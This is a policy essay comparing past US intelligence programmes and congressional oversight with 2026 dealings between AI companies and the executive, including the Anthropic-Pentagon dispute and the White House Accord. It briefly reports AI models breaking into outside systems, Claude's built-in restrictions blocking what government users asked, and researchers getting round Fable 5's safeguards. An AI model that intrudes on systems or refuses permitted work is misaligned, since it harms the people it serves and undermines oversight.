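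Presidents of both parties received political intelligence. Franklin Roosevelt asked the FBI to file the names of people who had sent telegrams opposing his defence policy. Truman received information on labour unions' negotiating plans, and Eisenhower received information on a Supreme Court justice's social contacts. Robert Kennedy, his brother's attorney general, received political information from wiretaps on Martin Luther King Jr. Lyndon Johnson asked for checks on the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in 1964, and got extensive reports from FBI bugs and wiretaps on that year's Democratic convention. Nixon authorised wiretaps that produced purely political and personal information.

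The agencies deceived presidents too. In 1970 the heads of the CIA and FBI signed a document for Nixon that correctly stated that opening mail was illegal, falsely claimed that the practice had stopped, and proposed resuming it. Nixon approved the plan and withdrew his approval five days later. The CIA kept opening letters throughout. Its officials knew this was illegal, but the concern they expressed was embarrassment if anyone found out.

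### How the NSA's watch lists grew

The NSA's watch lists began with a foreign purpose and came to serve a domestic one. A watch list held names and phrases that analysts looked for in intercepted messages. In the early 1960s the FBI gave the NSA the names of Americans who did business with Cuba, and the Secret Service asked the agency to look for threats to the president. Both requests were plausibly linked to national security, and the lists included few American names.

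In October 1967, after riots and antiwar marches, the Army asked the NSA whether foreign governments were controlling "peace" groups and "Black Power" organisations. A senior NSA official later called the request unprecedented. Other agencies then sent names directly to the NSA. Between 1967 and 1973, the lists contained the names of about 1,200 Americans, and the FBI submitted roughly 950 of them.

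In July 1969 the NSA gave the work a charter and a codename, MINARET. The charter covered foreign attempts to influence American groups, but also Americans whose activities might lead to civil disturbances, with no mention of a foreign link. In less than two years, work that began with a question about foreign control had expanded to allow monitoring of domestic protest. The agency sent out about 2,000 reports between 1969 and 1973. The Church Committee found no evidence in them of significant foreign control or support.

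The NSA became more secretive as the purpose of its surveillance widened. It left its name off the reports and kept them out of its normal files, which it did not do even with its most sensitive foreign intelligence. The messages were mostly personal and harmless. According to the committee, the agency was hiding the fact that it was watching Americans.

The executive branch ended MINARET itself. In 1973 prosecutors in a criminal case had to ask the intelligence agencies whether they had spied on the defendants, and a senior Justice Department official learned of the watch lists from the answers. He and the attorney general told the NSA that the lists were of "questionable legality". General Lew Allen, the NSA's new director, had already begun to doubt the programme and stopped sending out the reports. This is some evidence that officials can correct abuses without Congress, but it took six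 years and a court case that happened to reveal the lists.

### Telegrams from three companies

SHAMROCK is the closest precedent for a company dealing secretly with the security agencies. During the Second World War, censorship laws gave the military access to all international messages. The Army wanted to keep some of that access in peacetime, so on 18 August 1945 it sent two representatives to New York to ask the telegraph companies for foreign governments' messages.

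An official at ITT refused outright. A vice president of Western Union agreed to help unless the attorney general ruled it illegal. The Army then went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company to refuse. ITT's president agreed, and RCA's president was willing, as long as the attorney general approved.

The companies' lawyers all advised against it. A 1934 law barred telegraph companies from revealing the contents of customers' messages, and the executives also feared that the communications union would expose them. All three companies were nevertheless taking part by October, though the committee never found proof that the attorney general, Tom Clark, gave the promise they wanted.

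In December 1947 the defence secretary, James Forrestal, told ITT and RCA that he was speaking for President Truman and that they would not face prosecution. He warned them that he could not bind his successors.

Forrestal's office tried to make the arrangement legal in June 1948. Officials told the chairmen of the House and Senate Judiciary Committees about their dealings with the companies and asked for an amendment to the 1934 law. The Senate committee approved it in a closed session, but not unanimously, and let its chairman decide whether to send it to the full Senate. Forrestal's representative told the chairman the department didn't want a debate on the Senate floor, and the bill apparently went no further. A defence official thought the administration now had enough "ammunition" to keep the companies cooperating.

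At least two legislators therefore knew about SHAMROCK in its third year. Telling them did not stop it and may have helped officials reassure the companies. The companies got one more set of assurances, in 1949, and there is no evidence that they asked for more after that.

The NSA took over the programme when Truman created the agency in 1952. For the next decade its staff sorted paper tape and microfilm largely by hand, and there was probably too much material to select messages by their content. Then RCA started storing its telegrams on magnetic tape, and ITT soon did the same. By 1964 the NSA could search RCA's tapes electronically for any name on a watch list. The companies were still providing the same telegrams under the same understanding, but the agency could now find particular Americans in them. It didn't tell the companies this, and they never asked. In the programme's last two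 or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

Very few people understood the whole SHAMROCK operation. In 1946 only two or three people at each of two companies knew about it. Later, RCA and ITT staff in Washington thought they were helping the FBI. From 1966 to 1973 the NSA copied the tapes in a Manhattan office that the CIA provided and disguised as a television tape business. The couriers did not know what the agency was looking for. Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, believed that no president after Truman had known about SHAMROCK.

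The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, ended it on 15 May 1975, while the Senate was investigating. The NSA explained that the telegrams had lost their value and the risk of exposure had grown.

### New laws and new searches

The Church Committee did not believe that exposing the abuses would be enough to prevent more, so it asked for clear legal limits and effective oversight. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) links to the committee's findings. For most electronic surveillance inside the United States, a private promise from a defence secretary was no longer enough, and the government had to show a special court probable cause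 that its target was a foreign power or its agent.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect some Americans' international communications without going to the court created by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The administration claimed other legal authority for the programme. Goitein (2026) told senators in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* that the programme clearly violated FISA. Journalists exposed it in 2005, and in 2008 Congress added Section 702 to the act. Section 702 lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a court order for each target, under general procedures that the court reviews every year.

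Americans' messages to foreigners end up in the same databases, which the FBI and other agencies can search for an American's name without a warrant. Goitein listed baseless searches for the communications of protesters, journalists, campaign donors and members of Congress. She also said that a 2018 law required the FBI to get a warrant in certain criminal investigations, and that the bureau never complied in six years.

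Many improper searches had no political motive. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia article, puts the number of improper searches at more than 278,000 in the worst period, around 2020 and 2021. But it also describes an earlier month in which the FBI ran more than 70,000 searches as security checks on people who needed to enter its buildings. Carelessness on this scale is a serious failure, but it is very different from the campaign against King.

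According to the government's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, FBI searches for Americans' information fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, though the 2025 figure was higher than the year before. Congress tightened the rules in 2024. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), summarising a report by the federal privacy oversight board, said that an FBI office now reviews every such search and the Justice Department audits them weekly. In the HPSCI Minority's *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026), Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee called Section 702 the "most overseen" foreign intelligence tool, a description that would not have fit the watch lists of the 1960s.

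These figures may leave out a good deal. Goitein testified in January 2026 that the FBI had not tracked or audited one of its search methods, so the number of searches made that way is unknown. According to *Senators* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report, the surveillance court objected on 17 March to filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the legally required approvals and records. The court still approved another year of surveillance. The American Prospect (2026) reported that it had ordered agencies to redesign the filters. Like magnetic tape in the 1960s, the software apparently let analysts find Americans in a way that existing controls did not catch.

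The ruling remains secret. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, one from each party, asked the administration to publish it by 15 May, but it did not. Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator, told colleagues on 3 June that the ruling described "serious abuses", but he could give the details only in a classified letter, which senators had to read in a secure office. The government's usual 180-day limit for reviewing such rulings for release passed on 13 September. A year earlier, ODNI (2025), the office of the director of national intelligence, had published the court's previous March opinion within six months. Laperruque (2026) argued in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the delay was illegal, and the privacy group EPIC has sued for the ruling.

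Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, when Congress failed to renew it. Surveillance can continue under the March ruling, probably until 17 March 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The programme's only current legal basis is therefore an opinion the public can't read.

Oversight of the agencies is also weaker in some respects. President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the privacy board in January 2025. In June 2026 he told his choice for acting intelligence director to start shrinking the director's office, according to ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026). Members of Congress won some access to the surveillance court's proceedings in 2024, but they are still arguing with the Justice Department over the terms of that access. However, the court did find the problem with the filters,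 and several senators know what it found, whereas no court reviewed SHAMROCK.

### How closely this resembles secret AI

An AI company that tells only the NSA how fast its research is moving does something milder than the telegraph companies did. The AI company shares information about itself, probably legally, whereas the telegraph companies handed over their customers' private messages against legal advice. The NSA would still need access to the AI company's models before it could misuse them. The history is therefore better evidence of what officials may do with a secret capability than of the danger of disclosure alone.

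But SHAMROCK suggests how a modest arrangement can expand. Executives agreed to provide foreign governments' messages, took officials at their word and stopped asking questions. A better sorting method later let the NSA use the programme to watch Americans. AI models improve much faster than telegraph equipment did. If a company let the NSA use an internal model for one purpose, the next version might be able to do much more under the same agreement.

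SHAMROCK also weakens the case for letting an elected president decide what to do with secret information, because presidents apparently did not know about the programme for more than 20 years. The programme's need for many helpers also gave less protection than critics suggest, because most of the people who handled the telegrams over three decades knew too little to object.

Abuse doesn't require secrecy, either. The committee noted that the government openly detained 120,000 Japanese Americans during the Second World War, over the objections of the FBI's director. It said that victims of open measures, unlike victims of secret ones, know what the government is doing and can challenge it in court. They can, but in 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, so being able to challenge a policy may not help much in a crisis.

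The committee found that misuse recurred under six presidents in a row, four Democrats and two Republicans, so one bad leader or one party can't explain it. Its findings don't show how often secret capabilities lead to misuse. The Senate had told the committee to look for wrongdoing, and it spent most of its time on programmes where it expected to find some, though it did record cases in which domestic intelligence prevented violence, including a plan to ambush police officers and a plot to assassinate a visiting head of state. Calculating a rate would also require counting the secret programmes that officials never abused, which the committee did not try to do.

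## What AI companies and the executive give each other

In SHAMROCK, the telegraph companies handed over their customers' messages and got little in return beyond assurances that they wouldn't be prosecuted. AI companies and the executive branch have far more to give each other. A company can offer officials early access to a model, information about its abilities, and restraint, such as delaying a release or limiting it to a few customers. Officials can offer contracts, computing power, permission to export, light regulation and protection from rivals.

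If the two sides trade these things, telling the NSA that AI is speeding up AI research earns the company goodwill as well as serving as a safeguard. Both sides then have a reason to keep outsiders from disturbing the arrangement.

### How a trade could buy silence

Suppose a company tells the NSA that its models have tripled the speed of its research, and the NSA starts using the best of those models. If Congress found out, legislators might draft limits on automated research, and a committee might ask the NSA how it uses the model. The company could lose a customer and the NSA could lose the model, so both have reason to stay quiet without being asked. The arrangement would also get harder to end over time, as analysts build their work around the model and the company plans its data centres around government orders.

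Congress also loses some of its control over money. An agency that wants a new satellite normally has to ask Congress to pay for it, and members can refuse or attach conditions. The agency may not have to ask if it gets a capability from a company. In 2026 Anthropic spent substantial resources on securing critical software, at no cost to its national security customers. Even when an agency pays, the price may fit within a budget Congress has already approved. If the next version of the model does far more for the same price, members could approve the same budget line two years running without realising that the agency was buying something very different.

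Many dealings between companies and officials are harmless. In normal contracting, an agency pays for something it needs, on terms that other suppliers could accept. A favour is a benefit that the company would not have received on the merits, or that officials give in return for something unrelated, such as silence. Coercion means threatening a company with harm beyond losing the sale.

Timing alone can't show whether a disclosure led to a helpful federal decision. If a large company gets such a decision every two months for ordinary reasons, one will follow about half of its disclosures within a month, even if officials never connect the two.

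### The Pentagon's classified networks

In early May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks. According to the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used its existing AI platform, GenAI.mil, in five months. The department wanted several suppliers so that it would not depend on one. WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) reported that officials did not disclose the contracts' value, when the systems would start running, or which models would come first.

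Within days, Google, Microsoft and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed their testing agreements with CAISI. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) covered both these and the classified-network agreements, and noted that the reviews could affect how and when models reach the public. Giving CAISI early access to models for testing was neither necessary nor sufficient for a classified-network deal. Nvidia, Reflection, Amazon and Oracle joined the networks but were not on CAISI's list of testing partners, while Anthropic, which had let the government test its models since 2024, did not join.

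The terms of use seem to have mattered more. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered his department to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The condition was demanding, but it was public and applied to every supplier. On the available evidence, the agreements were normal contracting, although outsiders who haven't seen the prices can't rule out generous terms.

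The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, extended this approach to all national security agencies. The agencies must ensure that no company can disable or significantly change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Willing companies can get help vetting staff, protecting data centres and tracking foreign threats, and can take part in joint security research.

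Agency heads can give an offending company a waiver of up to a year if national security requires it. They must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require them to inform Congress. This provision leaves more room for favours than any other in the memorandum, because a company with a waiver would need officials' goodwill to keep its contract, and few people outside the executive might know about it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex. But Congress would keep a say over the proposed secure computing centres, since agencies can build them only if Congress funds them.

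### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and until the new agreements Claude was the only AI tool allowed in classified settings, according to the Examiner. The relationship broke down over how the military could use Claude.

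Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the most detailed account. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits on the use of Claude. Anthropic dropped all but two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when writing existing law.

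On 24 February 2026 Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would name it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. That label is meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat Anthropic as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

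Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave some of them six months to do so. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including non-military work. Yet on 4 March, after Hegseth had formally signed the designation, one of his under secretaries emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a new draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

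Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but found no basis for the wider penalties. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

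Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, passed in 2018, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it, and that one such refusal, at a health agency, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

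Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

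The courts have therefore not settled whether the label was lawful. But Hegseth's ultimatum was coercive whichever court is right, because he threatened Anthropic's business with other customers to change the terms of one sale. Although this is almost the opposite of a friendly exchange, it could still keep information from Congress, since a company that has seen a rival treated this way may not want to tell legislators anything the Pentagon would rather keep quiet.

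The law behind the first designation allowed it only if no milder measure was reasonably available, and required Hegseth to explain his decision to congressional committees. According to Lin's order, his letters to the committees did not describe any milder measures that the department had considered. The committees therefore could not tell from the letters whether he had met the law's condition.

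Anthropic kept working with other parts of the government during the dispute. It briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos. Amodei met White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together on the model. By then, according to press reports that Lin cited, the NSA had begun using Mythos, although the NSA is part of the department that had labelled Anthropic a risk.

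A sceptic could see the briefings and free help as an attempt to regain the administration's favour. If so, it achieved little, since the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in early June, according to MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, and the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models about a week later. A simpler explanation for the briefings is that Anthropic had a model that could find flaws in government systems and the agencies needed to fix those flaws.

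### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June export controls barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the controls followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted in June that the government had not published the order.

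The order gave officials a way to slow a company's research as well as its sales. The America First Policy Institute estimated that more than half of the researchers at leading AI companies are foreign nationals. If they can't use their company's best model, AI can't speed up their work as much. But a reportedly leaked copy of the order named only the two models, and the institute cited reports that Anthropic finished training a successor in late June, so foreign staff could apparently have used a more capable model while the controls on the older ones were in force.

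Officials eased the controls after what they called "progress" on the safeguards and on the risk of the models reaching hostile countries. Anthropic's announcement on 30 June, reproduced by Willison (2026), said that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls on both models. But the institute mentioned only Fable, and according to MLex's summary, the company described Mythos 5 as cleared for American organisations. The accounts may describe different stages of the easing.

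Someone who believes in an exchange of favours could argue that lifting a restriction is a benefit, and that Anthropic must have given something in return. It may well have improved its safeguards, which is what a regulator should ask for. There is no public evidence that it also promised silence or better access for the agencies. But without the order or the terms for lifting it, outsiders have to rely on what Anthropic and the government say.

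Both companies faced pressure, but the White House treated OpenAI more gently that month. It asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6 and did not issue an export order. The White House could have been favouring OpenAI because it had accepted the Pentagon's terms. A request could also have been enough because OpenAI had not yet released its model, whereas Anthropic's models already had users. The available accounts don't show which explanation is right.

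### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked Congress for

In 2026 the companies took several of their largest requests to Congress. They would have had little reason to do so if they relied entirely on private deals with the executive.

On 26 May Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the four party leaders in the House and Senate to ask for "strategic compute", a reserve of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff that the government could use to run advanced AI. He compared it to the country's emergency oil reserve, and argued that models improve within months while new computing centres take much longer to build. He also wanted Congress and the administration to look beyond a single funding request, citing a New York Times report that the White House had approved $9 billion to help spy agencies catch up on AI.

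OpenAI would probably benefit, since agencies need powerful computers to run its models. Lehane pointed to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had run OpenAI's o3 model on one of its supercomputers. But this was ordinary lobbying, since the letter stated what OpenAI wanted and Congress could say no. Congress could also attach conditions to the money, such as requiring agencies to report which company's models they were running and why. The letter mentioned progress in geometry and hacking, but not how much of OpenAI's own research its models were doing.

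OpenAI went further on that subject in its June blueprint for federal rules. It wrote that it saw early signs of AI speeding up AI development, and that no single laboratory, company or interest group should decide the pace. Under the blueprint, companies would publish how they track this progress, and a stronger CAISI would develop ways to measure it. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, welcomed published reports as one of the easiest parts of the plan to carry out, but pointed out that the companies would write them and decide what to leave out. CAISI would develop its measurements with the companies it was measuring.

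In the blueprint, OpenAI also asked for relief from regulation. Under its plan, Congress would write the main parts of several state AI laws into federal law and then override the states. Khan warned that if Congress did this before CAISI's methods existed, companies might face no working rules, state or federal. CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a company could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. These terms would suit OpenAI, but it proposed them openly and also asked for more public information about research acceleration, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to confine the subject to the security agencies.

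Anthropic published its own framework eight days later. It proposed a testing system like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic also privately circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October and which was apparently less strict. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic then promised to make that wording more precise.

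By October, Anthropic had lost its appeal over the supply-chain label and signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Companies often ask for less when they want a bill to pass, and a court hearing also protects a company from sudden orders like the one Anthropic received in June, so the dates alone don't show that it softened its proposals in return for something. The draft does show that secrecy can affect dealings with Congress too, because some legislators knew what Anthropic was proposing while the public did not.

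### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was the closest that any event of 2026 came to an open exchange of company promises for light regulation. Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September, after several companies had disclosed that their models broke into outside systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described four layers of checks. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, bring in an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this.

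The accord created no new regulatory requirements, and Trump said companies should police themselves. He called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as settling the matter, while Amodei called it only "a start". The text left open the possibility of making the measures law later.

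In early December the administration set deadlines, and Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check against.

Like the evaluators already working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, the auditors might learn how much AI was speeding up a company's research. But the accord has them report to the company's directors. Legislators would see the reports only if the company shared them or a committee demanded them.

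The companies gained some protection from new rules, and President Trump gained a public commitment to safety without going through Congress. This resembles an exchange, though the promises were public and Trump may have given up very little, since he had resisted new AI rules before the companies signed. Members of Congress also kept working on their own bills after the accord.

### Why rivalry gives only limited protection

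Competition among several AI companies should make it hard for one of them to keep an arrangement with officials secret, because a rival that lost business as a result would have a strong reason to expose it. There were also signs of solidarity in the Anthropic case. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and several technology industry associations filed another.

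But competition also strengthens the government's position. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised the same concerns. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. The deal shows how little leverage a single company has when others will accept the terms it refuses, though the timing doesn't show that OpenAI had arranged to replace Anthropic. If the Pentagon asked several companies to keep their research pace confidential, each might agree for fear of losing business to the rest.

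The public conflict between Anthropic and the administration is better evidence against a general exchange of favours. Anthropic sued the government twice, which a company with a cosy arrangement would be unlikely to do. But while the two sides fought over how the military could use Claude, they cooperated on Mythos. Later in the year, Anthropic was among the companies that privately warned officials about encryption. Public hostility on one subject is therefore weak evidence about whether the same people are keeping quiet together about another.

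No document or witness has yet linked a benefit from the executive to a company's silence about research acceleration. The executive's coercion of companies is much better documented, partly because a penalised company can sue, as Anthropic did, and the government then has to produce its emails and memos, while a company that receives a favour has no reason to sue.

A legal duty to report the pace of research to Congress would help a company in either position. The company could cite the law to refuse a request for silence, and officials would find it harder to punish the company for a disclosure that all its rivals also had to make.

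## Whether secret briefings have let legislators restrain the executive

Two legislators learned of SHAMROCK in 1948, and the programme ran for another 27 years. Other secret briefings have given legislators more influence. How much they had depended mainly on when they heard, how much they could check, and what they could withhold if they objected.

### Seven legislators and the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at first told Congress nothing about its purpose. General Leslie Groves, who directed it, ruled that nobody should learn its secrets merely because of rank or office, and applied the rule to members of Congress. The Army paid for the work with money Congress had already given it for engineering and war production.

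The administration could no longer hide the Manhattan Project from congressional leaders once the project needed at least $600 million for the financial year beginning in July 1944. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, President Roosevelt then told the war secretary, Henry Stimson, and two colleagues to brief the leaders of both parties. On 18 February 1944 three House leaders heard what the project had cost, how destructive the bomb might be and how it fitted into plans for winning the war. Four senators heard the same in June.

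The seven received plenty of detail, but the officials wanted funding and silence from them, not their judgement, and the seven promised both at once. Pry (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, quotes Groves's recollection that the House leaders would tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question certain items. Pry argues that the project would have been impossible without these leaders, and rejects the common belief that Congress played no part in the bomb. That may be right, but neither history mentions any of the seven asking for a change to the project. The seven kept the secret, while Soviet agents got it from people working on the bomb.

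Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman outside this group, got further by threatening the project's funding. In February 1945 the War Department asked a House subcommittee to let it move more funds into the project. Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, described what followed in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945). He told the subcommittee in a closed session that the project had already cost $1.2 billion, then declined to answer several other questions. Engel, who sat on the Appropriations Committee and had heard rumours of waste, said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson replied that he himself did not know the nature of the project.

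The House was due to debate the funds within days, so Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads. Engel agreed not to object on the House floor in return for a promise that he could visit part of the project. In May he and four colleagues spent two days at the Tennessee plant and came back satisfied that the Army had spent the money well.

Engel's threat got him a chance to look for waste, but no say in the bomb's purpose. Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated war spending, had less success than Engel. The War Department refused to let the committee visit the plant in Washington state, and Stimson persuaded Truman to postpone his inquiry until after the war.

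### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress took a much stronger position after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to run the programme and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, to oversee it. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of everything it did. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission suggested a similar committee for intelligence, and the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* examined how the original had worked.

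The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had about 20 staff when the law allowed most committees four professionals and six clerks, and it could also use the Atomic Energy Commission's experts. It handled nearly all legislation on atomic energy. From 1951, the commission had to submit certain decisions, such as sharing secret atomic data with another country, to the committee 30 days before acting on them. Congress later required the commission to get regular approval for its construction projects, and from 1963 for all its activities.

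The committee used these powers. In the 1950s the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, withheld some information from the committee because he was also advising President Eisenhower in confidence. Committee members opposed him fiercely, and in 1958 he turned down another term. His successor, John McCone, won confirmation after assuring the committee that he shared its view of how to run the commission. He later sided with the committee even when this meant opposing the president's budget policies.

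But the committee mostly pushed the executive to go faster. It pressed for the hydrogen bomb, nuclear submarines and civilian nuclear power, and refused to accept budget limits that ruled out projects it wanted. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who studied the committee in 1961, thought the country would almost certainly have spent much less on atomic energy without it. By the 1970s critics thought it too close to the programme. Common Cause, a campaign group, portrayed the committee in 1976 as a "huckster" for the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it the next year.

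The committee also withheld information from the rest of Congress. Stuart Symington served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had. He learned the number after joining the joint committee in 1971, and was shocked by its close relations with the commission and the Pentagon.

The joint committee on AI that Deeks proposed could develop the same habits. If its members joined mainly to help the United States beat China, they might respond to news of faster AI research by helping AI companies get more computing power. The new committee would also lack one of the old committee's powers, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by resolution alone.

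### Rockefeller's letter

The Gang of Eight began as a way to tell Congress more. In 1980 President Carter told the intelligence committees about an attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran only after it had failed. Birch Bayh, the Senate committee's chairman, suggested that future presidents could at least tell a smaller group of members, and Congress allowed them to do so for the most sensitive covert actions.

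The eight legislators who receive these briefings cannot veto a covert action. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* explains that they can object to the president, or persuade their committees not to refill the reserve fund from which the CIA pays for new covert actions. To persuade the committees, they would have to tell them something about the action. The law's sponsors expected the eight to decide when to tell the committees, but the committees do not seem to have written any rules for doing so.

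President George W. Bush's administration similarly restricted briefings on the NSA's warrantless surveillance. It first briefed four leaders of the intelligence committees on 25 October 2001, after the programme had begun. Members and staff received 17 briefings, by the NSA's later count, before the press exposed the programme in December 2005.

Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, attended a briefing on the surveillance on 17 July 2003 and sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter the same day. Media Matters (2006) quotes much of the letter. He wrote that the activities raised "profound oversight issues", that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that the secrecy rules stopped him from consulting staff or counsel. He concluded that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities", but the surveillance continued.

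Republicans disputed what the letter showed. The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A 'CYA'* quotes an interview in which Cheney dismissed it as self-protection and said that everybody in the crucial meetings had "signed up" to the programme. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, told reporters he was "puzzled" by the letter and argued that a senator has real tools for influencing the executive (The Washington Times, 2005). In a statement reproduced in beSpacific's *AG, VP Issue Statements on Legal Underpinnings of Electronic Surveillance Program*, Rockefeller said the administration had never given members a chance to approve or disapprove the programme and had forbidden them to tell colleagues about it. Shrader's *Democrats say briefings on domestic wiretapping weren't approvals* reports that other Democrats also denied that listening to a briefing meant approving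 the programme.

Roberts had a point. Rockefeller could have asked to see the president, or voted against the NSA's budget without saying why. But he would have been acting on a suspicion he had no way to check.

Justice Department lawyers, who could check the legal basis for the Bush administration's surveillance programme, had much more effect than the legislators who were briefed on it. Until 2003, a single lawyer in the office that advises the executive on the law had written the opinions supporting the programme. Two colleagues who then gained access noticed that he had left out a wartime section of the surveillance law that undercut his argument. The department concluded that parts of the programme had no legal basis. In March 2004 several senior officials came close to resigning over it, and Bush changed the programme. These lawyers could read the opinions, had the training to find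 the mistake and had months to work on it. They also belonged to the executive, so their success is evidence for internal checks as well as for giving overseers documents.

Legislators got more information once the programme was public. In 2006 Rockefeller sent the NSA 450 legal and operational questions and spent six and a half hours there going over the answers. He still could not get an investigation. In *Vice Chairman Rockefeller's Statement on the Senate Intelligence Committee's Failure to Vote*, Rockefeller (2006) complained that Roberts had used a procedural manoeuvre to block a vote on his proposal. The surveillance came under court supervision in 2007, and Congress rewrote the law in 2008.

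### The CIA's prisons

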